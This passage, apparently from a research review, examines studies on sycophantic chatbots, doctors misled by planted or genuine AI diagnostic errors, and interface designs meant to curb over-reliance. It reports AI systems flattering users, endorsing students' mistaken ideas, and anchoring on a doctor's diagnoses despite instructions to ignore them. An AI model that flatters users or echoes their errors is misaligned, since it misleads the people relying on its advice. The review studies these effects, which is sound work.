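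The convergence of 0.22 is probably a little too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Someone already set on cooperating can't move further in that direction, so any conversation that unsettles people will narrow the gap. When the researchers measured these three tasks by how sure people were of their choices, instead of by the choices themselves, the convergence fell to 0.14.

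The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the change was at least marginally significant. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 30 tasks.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the convergence without pushing people's choices apart. The margin of error around the −0.03 rules out a divergence of more than about 0.04. The more sycophantic chatbot did leave people surer of their side, though. When the researchers asked after the chat how sure people were that the best choice lay above a certain value rather than below it, people with opposite leanings disagreed more than they would have without a chatbot.

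On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors and were more confident after talking to the ordinary chatbot, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. The more sycophantic version raised confidence just as much, but it is less clear that the increase was justified. Its effect on errors shrank from 0.10 to 0.04 when the analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks, and chance could explain an effect that small. The other 23 tasks had no correct answer, so nobody can check whether the added confidence was deserved.

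Few experts predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Of the 249, 82.3% predicted divergence, and only 10.0% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey had just asked the experts about sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it. The experts who went on to make predictions for individual tasks predicted a small average divergence of 0.08.

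### Why slanted advice can still inform

Suppose two people estimate the same tax bill, one at $10,000 and the other at $20,000. The chatbot calculates $14,000 but moves its answer $2,000 towards each user's estimate, so it tells the first $12,000 and the second $16,000. If both users know about this adjustment, they can work back to $14,000. If each then moves halfway from their own estimate to that figure, they end up at $12,000 and $17,000. The gap between them halves, from $10,000 to $5,000, even though the chatbot gave both of them flattering answers.

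Conlon and Schwardmann give a general version of this argument:

change in the gap = weight on the advice × (2 × unexpected slant − original gap)

In the example, the users expect all of the slant, so the change is 0.5 × (0 − 10,000), or −$5,000. If they did not know that the chatbot shaded its answers, the unexpected slant would be $2,000 and the change would be 0.5 × (4,000 − 10,000), or −$3,000, so they would still converge, but by less. The chatbot would drive these trusting users apart only if its two answers were further apart than their own estimates had been.

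The argument works because the slanted answers still depend on the true bill. But Batista and Griffiths explain that in the number puzzle, examples chosen to fit a guess would look the same whichever rule was true, so users could learn nothing about the true rule by correcting for the slant.

The transcripts support the idea that the chatbot's information made choices converge. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. The balance of arguments predicted convergence better than the amount of flattery did. Choices converged no more in longer chats than in shorter ones, which counts against the idea that people simply used the time to think again. These are correlations, because users helped steer what the chatbot talked about.

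According to Conlon and Schwardmann, slanted advice stops helping when the slant is much stronger than people are used to, or when people are too inexperienced to expect it. The more sycophantic chatbot fits the first case. To examine the second, they compared people who use AI at least weekly with people who use it less often. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 among frequent users and by only 0.07 among the others, a change that could be due to chance.

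Frequent users also rated the conversations as considerably more useful, so the difference may come from the weight they gave the advice rather than from their experience. By the formula, more weight also means more convergence. The experiment did not measure how much slant people expected, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

To see how typical their chatbots were, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's side, but none did so as strongly as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. The strength of this bias has shown no clear trend since 2024. The test covered only first replies, so it can't show whether some models become more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

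The conversations also differed from everyday use in a way that probably helped. People had to chat for at least two and a half minutes, and those whose conversations were rated the most engaged and relevant earned an extra 25 cents. This design prevented premature closure, which can happen at home when someone closes the window after one agreeable reply, before any objection has come up.

### Compared with no AI, or with an AI that disagrees

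Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in a quarrel, read one reply from an adviser and wrote a message to the other person. The quarrels came from an online forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In each experiment, some people got advice that took their side and the rest got advice that disapproved of what they had done.

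People whose adviser took their side felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined quarrels and by 1.0 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends in other ways, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. In their messages to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose adviser had disapproved. Telling people that the advice came from a human rather than an AI did not significantly change these effects.

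Everyone in these experiments received advice, either flattering or critical. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says the comparison model was instructed to be critical. In the experiment with real quarrels, the published differences imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 on average with the flattering chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. The flattery, the criticism or both could have produced this difference. If people who had talked to no chatbot would also have rated themselves at 5.2, for example, the criticism produced all of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

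The decision experiment shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but it had no measurable effect on the gap compared with no chatbot. Without the group that had no chatbot, the first result would have been the main finding and would have looked like proof that flattering AI drives people to extremes.

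The two comparisons serve different purposes. A person wondering whether to consult a chatbot about a quarrel needs to know what they would have done without it, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't show. A company deciding how its chatbot should respond needs a comparison between chatbots. The imagined quarrels give it good evidence against flattery, because outside readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was right, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may not have been at fault.

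The subject matter may also explain some of the difference in results. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and other tasks, but the estimated convergence in the moral tasks was only 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.14. Those tasks also involved small sums and strangers. Someone who has fallen out with a sister has a reputation and years of grievances to defend, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have a stronger effect in such cases.

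Whether people want flattery also depends on the alternative. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering advice as better than critical advice, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. People seem to prefer support to criticism, without wanting more support than ordinary chatbots already give. This weakens the case that demand will push companies to make chatbots ever more flattering, but it gives companies little reason to make them less flattering.

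### Political views and programming errors

The first experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, had both kinds of comparison. According to Hedrih's (2026) *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, another with one told to validate their views, and a third with one told to question them. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs.

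Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with the group that talked about pets, the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The two effects therefore differ by almost 5 points, nearly twice the effect of validation alone. The validating chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain. The chatbot without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to.

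These results agree with the decision experiment more than the two papers' titles suggest. In both, an ordinary chatbot did not push people significantly further in the direction they already favoured, while one instructed to take their side made them more certain of it. The results still differ on whether strong flattery also changes people's positions. It shifted political views slightly, but did not measurably shift positions on the 30 decisions.

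Rathje and colleagues also found that after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This broader overconfidence could outlast the conversation and affect other decisions, but the study measured it only after brief chats.

*Invisible Saboteurs*, by Bo and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that flattery can spoil a piece of work. In the study, 24 students who were new to machine learning each tried to repair two programs, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. One chatbot endorsed students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them.

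With the endorsing chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and ended up with worse programs. Unhelpful over-reliance made up 47.4% of their interactions with that chatbot and 3% with the other. Measuring only how much they used the AI would not have revealed this, because they relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree.

This experiment had no group working alone either, so it doesn't show whether students would be better off with no assistant. Its better chatbot was also unusually good, because a separate AI model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them on to both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot would have to find the misconceptions itself. The results therefore show what students lose when a well-informed assistant agrees with them instead of correcting them.

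The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described flattering advice as "objective" or "fair". These reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced users knowingly correct for the slant. But the tax example shows that users' choices can converge even if they don't, as long as the chatbot's answers to people who disagree are closer together than those people's initial views. A chatbot that endorses each student's own mistake does not meet this condition.

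## Doctors given wrong diagnoses by a language model

The students who repaired those programs were new to machine learning, so they had little knowledge to help them notice a chatbot's mistake. Doctors have years of training and usually some idea of the diagnosis before they ask anyone, so experiments with them can show how far expertise protects people from a wrong answer. Researchers have also used these experiments to compare ways of presenting the advice.

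Suppose a 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. A blood test finds antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. An AI suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), an incurable disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A doctor who accepts this diagnosis and moves on to the next patient has stopped too early, because ALS doesn't explain the antibodies. Asking what could cause them would have been enough to make the doctor reconsider.

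This patient comes from a trial in Pakistan, and *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes her case. The AI supported its diagnosis by citing an electromyogram (a recording of the muscles' electrical activity) that the doctors had never received. Anyone who compared the advice with the notes could have caught the error.

### Six cases, three with planted errors

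In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases. For each case they could consult their usual reference works and a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they were free to ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations given to 22 randomly chosen doctors. The other 22 received the recommendations unaltered.

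Under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors were scored on their reasoning as well as their final answer. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing which participants had received the errors.

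| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The trial was small, but the planned sample of 50 could have detected a difference of 8 points, and the observed loss was 14.

Only half of the recommendations were wrong, so these averages understate the damage that a wrong one did. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole loss fell on the other three. Wrong advice then lowered the reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points and the share of correct top diagnoses by about 37 points. The gap between right and wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment was 39.5 points, so doctors working on their own subject were hardly less affected than people solving puzzles. (Some doctors may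 have spotted an error and then distrusted the sound advice on the next case. In that case, part of the loss fell on the unaltered cases, and wrong advice did less damage than this.)

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the doctors who saw them, those doctors made about 52 fewer correct top diagnoses per 100 altered cases because of the wrong advice.

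These losses are measured against the scores of doctors given good advice. Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their trial can't show whether doctors given some wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that did have such a group. Among its 58 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Wrong advice seems to have lowered scores by almost the same amount, 28 points, which suggests that doctors given a wrong recommendation did about as well as they would have with no AI. This comparison is rough, because the two trials had different participants and quite different average scores.

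In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. They were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI than when they worked alone. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

A colleague may mislead doctors just as easily as a language model does. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which internal medicine specialists adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human specialist. The losses in Qazi and colleagues' trial may therefore reflect how doctors treat any consultant who sounds competent.

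### What training adds

A course on AI is an obvious remedy, and the doctors in the Pakistani trials had all taken one. With no untrained doctors to compare them with, nobody can tell how much the course helped, as Bihorac points out. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from the planted errors.

Trained Pakistani doctors gained 27.5 points from using a language model, while untrained American doctors in an earlier trial gained almost nothing. Training may not explain the difference, because the Pakistani doctors scored 42.6% without AI and the American doctors 74%, which left the Pakistani doctors far more room to improve. The Pakistani doctors could also have gained more, since the model working alone outscored those who could consult it by 11.5 points. A good course would have to teach doctors to accept more of the model's sound advice as well as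 to catch its errors.

Medical students who noticed that an AI had influenced their diagnoses apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five improved their ranking, 26 made it worse and the rest did neither. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than the rest did.

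Medical experience gives doctors more protection against wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI suggested the right category for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

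### A traffic light beside each diagnosis

The next remedy puts a warning on the screen at the moment of the decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors, this time for everyone. Half of the trial tested a *nudge*, a small change to the display that leaves people free to choose as they like. Doctors in the control group saw the recommendations alone, while those in the treatment group also saw two cues:

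- a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests
- a percentage and a coloured light showing how far three other language models, from different families, supported this particular recommendation

Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, gives the rules for the light. It turned red if the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if their support was 100%. Anything in between was orange. For example, if ChatGPT usually got 85% of test cases right, an average of 60% would turn the light red and 90% would turn it orange. Even a green light came with a standard caution.

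Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The registered scoring gave the top diagnosis roughly 60% of the marks, much more than earlier trials had. If the whole gain came from the top diagnosis, the nudge led doctors to the right disease in about 13 more cases out of 100.

The 7.6 points is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show by itself whether doctors accepted fewer wrong diagnoses, more right ones, or both. Since half the cases had errors, the two effects combine as follows:

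overall gain = (gain on flawed cases + gain on sound cases) ÷ 2

If the nudge made no difference to scores on the sound cases, it raised scores on the flawed ones by 15.2 points, about half the drop that wrong advice caused in the first trial. But the same average could also arise if red and orange lights put doctors off some good advice, or if green lights led them to accept more of it. The table covers these possibilities and estimates the result in a hospital where only one recommendation in 20 is wrong.

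| Assumed effect on sound cases | Implied effect on flawed cases | Effect with one flawed case in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | +20.2 points | −3.7 points |
| none | +15.2 points | +0.8 points |
| +5 points | +10.2 points | +5.3 points |

All three rows fit the trial's result equally well. In ordinary use, the nudge could therefore be harmful, nearly useless or very helpful, depending on how it affected doctors' acceptance of right advice. Its effect on wrong advice would matter less than in the trial because wrong advice would be less common.

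The signal came from three other models and did not depend on knowing the right answer, so a hospital could reproduce it by sending each case to three more models. That would cost a little money and share the patient's details with more companies.

It is less certain that the signal would work as well on genuine errors. Qazi and colleagues wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no reason to expect the same mistakes from the other models. Genuine errors often occur because the case is misleading, as when a rare disease looks like a common one. The other models may then make the same error, and the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

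False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. When one in 20 is wrong, only 30% are, and doctors who notice this may stop paying attention to the light.

The reminder of ChatGPT's usual accuracy might have reduced the benefit of the light. Qazi and colleagues included it to give doctors realistic expectations, but a score from standard tests was a poor guide to a set of cases in which half of the advice was wrong. Through anchoring, a high percentage at the top of the screen could make people trust whatever appeared below it. Because doctors in the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't show whether the reminder helped, hurt or made no difference. Researchers have also tested displays of confidence outside medicine, with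 different users and stakes.

If three other models can detect a wrong diagnosis, they can probably also suggest a better one. A hospital might do better to show the doctor the models' diagnoses than to turn them into a colour. The trial didn't compare the two approaches.

### Who makes the first assessment

In late 2023, giving doctors a language model had little effect on their diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared 25 American doctors who had access to GPT-4 with 25 who had only their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases when the researchers wrote the prompt. The doctors with access would have scored much higher by copying those answers, so they either relied on GPT-4 too little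 or did not know how to get good answers from it.

Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a later trial by Goh's group found that GPT-4 improved doctors' treatment decisions, though the doctors took longer. It also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one, but the size of the benefit varied between studies, many of which were at risk of bias.

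In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring to test whether a more structured way of working would help. They instructed GPT-4 to assess each case separately from the doctor and then produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. Nearly all of the 70 American doctors in the trial worked in internal medicine. Some saw the AI's assessment before writing their own. The others wrote their own first, pasted it into the chat with the case, read the AI's response and could then revise their answers.

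Doctors averaged 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the parts of the score that matter most for a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors did 8.9 points better when the AI went first (margin of error about 8 points).

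The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI. Part of their improvement might have come from looking at the case a second time, and no group took a second look without AI for comparison. Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the improvement over the earlier trial, because the unaided scores and the AI's own scores were similar in both. But the doctors in the later trial had more experience with chatbots.

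Anchoring predicts that doctors who see the AI's diagnosis first will end up closer to it. That helps when the AI is better than the doctor, as it was here, and does harm when the AI is wrong. The results on final diagnoses and next steps fit this prediction. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not test the prediction that going first protects doctors when the AI is wrong. Even with an AI this good, when doctors went first, their final diagnosis or next steps got worse after the consultation in 12 of 146 cases and improved in 52.

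Other evidence is mixed on whether it helps doctors to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially if it came with an explanation. But Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds with an AI that gradually became less reliable. Giving their own judgment first did not make them more accurate overall, although it should have helped in this situation.

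Whether doctors should make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that going first lowers doctors' scores by 3 points when the AI is right, because they cling to their own ideas, and raises them by 15 points when it is wrong. Going first is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong in more than one case in six. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, so its error rate was well above one in six. But the 20 doctors in the comparison ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 15.9% of the cases they reviewed, so going first would have protected few correct answers.

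Telling the AI what the doctor thinks causes another problem. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases after the trial. When the AI had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all of them 48% of the time. When it had gone first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses were on its list only 3% of the time. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers, but it seems to have anchored on them anyway. A doctor who reads such a list as an independent second opinion will become too confident, like the user of a sycophantic chatbot. (The 3% is also surprising if doctors were anchoring on the AI, since those who went second had its five diagnoses in front of them when they wrote their own three.)

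Bihorac suggests that the doctor and the AI should each record an assessment before either sees the other's. Agreement between them would then count as evidence. This step would have been easy to add to the trial, because the software would only have had to withhold the doctor's answers until the AI had finished.

### A list, a chain of reasoning or a bare answer

The AI can also present the same diagnosis in different ways. Doctors often write a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, partly to avoid settling on one too soon (premature closure). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that a list supplied by an AI may make premature closure more likely.

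The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses. One group had no AI. The second saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers didn't add errors to the advice, because GPT-4 already made enough.

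| | Bare answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Radiologists given this format also did 7.2 points better than those given a bare answer and 9.7 points better than those given a list.

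One patient, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for years, had a mass behind that eye and others in her liver. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, a benign inflammation, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. The correct diagnosis, a melanoma that had started in the eye, was not on the list. In the step-by-step version, GPT-4's output linked the long blindness to an old disease of the eye itself and gave melanoma as the diagnosis. A radiologist who works down the list can reject four of the five diagnoses and feel thorough without considering any that the list left out.

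Radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis far more often when it headed a list of five than when it appeared alone. Anchoring would predict the opposite, because the other four diagnoses offer alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seemed complete. They cite research on *fault trees*, diagrams of the ways a system can fail, which found that people tend to overlook causes the diagram leaves out. A differential diagnosis may help because the doctor has to work it out, and a doctor who is given one skips that work.

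The comparison is flawed because the format changed GPT-4's advice as well as how it was presented. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list, five when it gave only an answer and four when it reasoned step by step, so the percentages for wrong diagnoses come from different sets of cases. Radiologists may also have reached some of the same wrong answers without help.

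Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare answer. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two formats. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. A list may do little harm as long as the right diagnosis is at the top.

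An explanation can also consist of sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from a language model with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

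By Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, the doctors accepted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. The two ratios add up to well above 1, so the doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. However, their results depended heavily on the sources.

| | A source seemed to support the answer | No source did |
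|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Relying on the sources was reasonable. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But relying on sources also left the doctors vulnerable to wrong answers with convincing sources, and they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a half to four-fifths. The doctors also judged the sources after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have been more likely to think the sources supported it.

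## Search and chat tools that make people think before they accept

The dermatology doctors who consulted a language model had to judge each of its sources before they could change their answers. Most search and chat tools don't require this kind of step, so people can copy the first reply and leave. Researchers have tried adding one, hoping that people will notice omissions and errors in the replies.

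### Questions during a search

*Metacognitive prompts* are short questions that direct people's attention to their own thinking, including what they have assumed or overlooked. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, tested them on 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students had 25 minutes to research how advances in AI are affecting education, using only Perplexity, an AI search tool that answers in prose and links to its sources. They took notes as if for an essay.

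Twenty of the students, chosen at random, also saw prompts next to their notes. No existing software could pick the right moments for prompts, so a researcher watched each student's screen over Zoom and sent them according to fixed rules, at least two minutes apart.

| Purpose | When it appeared | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Set expectations | at the start | "Think about the qualities you want Perplexity's responses to have." |
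| Compare the reply with expectations | after a reply, up to three times | "How closely does the response align with what you expected?" |
| Find gaps in understanding | during a pause, up to twice | a question about anything unclear, with advice to open the sources or ask more |
| Broaden the search | when the student kept to one viewpoint, up to twice | "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" |
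| Sum up | when the student had finished, or four minutes before the end | "Write a summary of the main points you have learned about this topic." |

In the results, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompts had no effect.

| | With prompts | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics explored | 4.90 | 2.60 | 0.006 |
| Queries | 6.20 | 4.25 | 0.053 |
| Sources opened | 3.75 | 2.75 | 0.144 |
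| Minutes spent | 18.2 | 16.3 | 0.636 |
| Pursued an idea through further queries | 80% | 50% | 0.047 |
| Stopped within 10 minutes | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 | not given |

Only the rise in topics is well supported. An exact test is safer for groups this small, and it gives a *p* of about 0.10 for pursuing an idea and 0.09 for stopping early. The prompt to sum up may also have prolonged some sessions, because it came just as students said they had finished.

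Students covered the extra topics partly because they did as the prompts suggested. Singh and colleagues counted advantages and disadvantages as two topics, so a student who responded to the question about missing perspectives by asking for the disadvantages scored higher. This was still an improvement for some. One student realised that Perplexity had listed only benefits, and that the notes did the same. But nobody graded the notes or checked them for errors, so the experiment shows that students searched more widely but doesn't show whether their answers were better. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, describes the opposite failure, in which people keep querying an AI without reaching a conclusion, though the paper is a theory without data.

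Four of the six students who received no prompts and stopped early had entered only the question they were given. They thought the first answer covered the subject, partly because it was so general. Another student without prompts saw no reason to doubt replies that matched what they already believed. One student who did receive prompts still gave up because Perplexity seemed to repeat itself.

A single query was not enough for the task, because the instructions were to gain a complete understanding and find evidence from reliable sources. But the students never had to write the essay and received $20 however long they searched, so they lost nothing by stopping early.

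### Answer first, wait, or ask

Students could ignore the prompts, but a stricter form of cognitive forcing hides the advice until people have done something else. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

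Some people saw the suggestion and a short explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They gave their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The three designs produced similar results, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
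|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people catch the AI's errors, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Across all meals, the designs made no measurable difference. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong should have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points, but the score rose by only one. People using the designs therefore probably did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, because they rejected more good advice. The margin of error is wide, however, so they may have done no worse.

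If the loss is real, forcing people to think before they accept an answer is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ (19 + 5)). That is over twice the 9% error rate Oumi found for Google's AI Overviews.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but chance could explain both differences. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing over-reliance and pleasing users. Their main evidence is that, when the AI was wrong, people did worst with the systems they trusted and liked most. Some of that correlation would appear whatever the design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes.

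The trade-off is clearest among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thought. With the forcing designs, they followed the wrong choice 57% of the time instead of 77%, but they liked and trusted those designs significantly less than the simpler ones. Among everyone else, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the ratings barely changed.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

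### Provocations about an AI's plan

A chatbot's draft contains many choices, so there is no single suggestion to hold back. Many tools now show a plan of their steps, and a designer can ask users about that plan instead. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions, called *provocations*, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Provocations are meant to make users look for weaknesses in an AI's work.

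In the experiment, 214 people each reviewed five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, including an essay and a summary of a news article, along with the plan behind each piece. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing step, and the error carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, and then did one of four things:

- 45 people picked a step and identified an assumption behind it.
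- 50 people picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people did both.
- 60 people just clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The people who looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. These two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the people who had only clicked a button. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. Users still rated the what-if question as more helpful, so their ratings did not reflect which question worked better.

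The control group also had reasons to think hard, which would make any benefit harder to detect. They had to rate the work twice and write feedback, and they were offered a bonus for good feedback.

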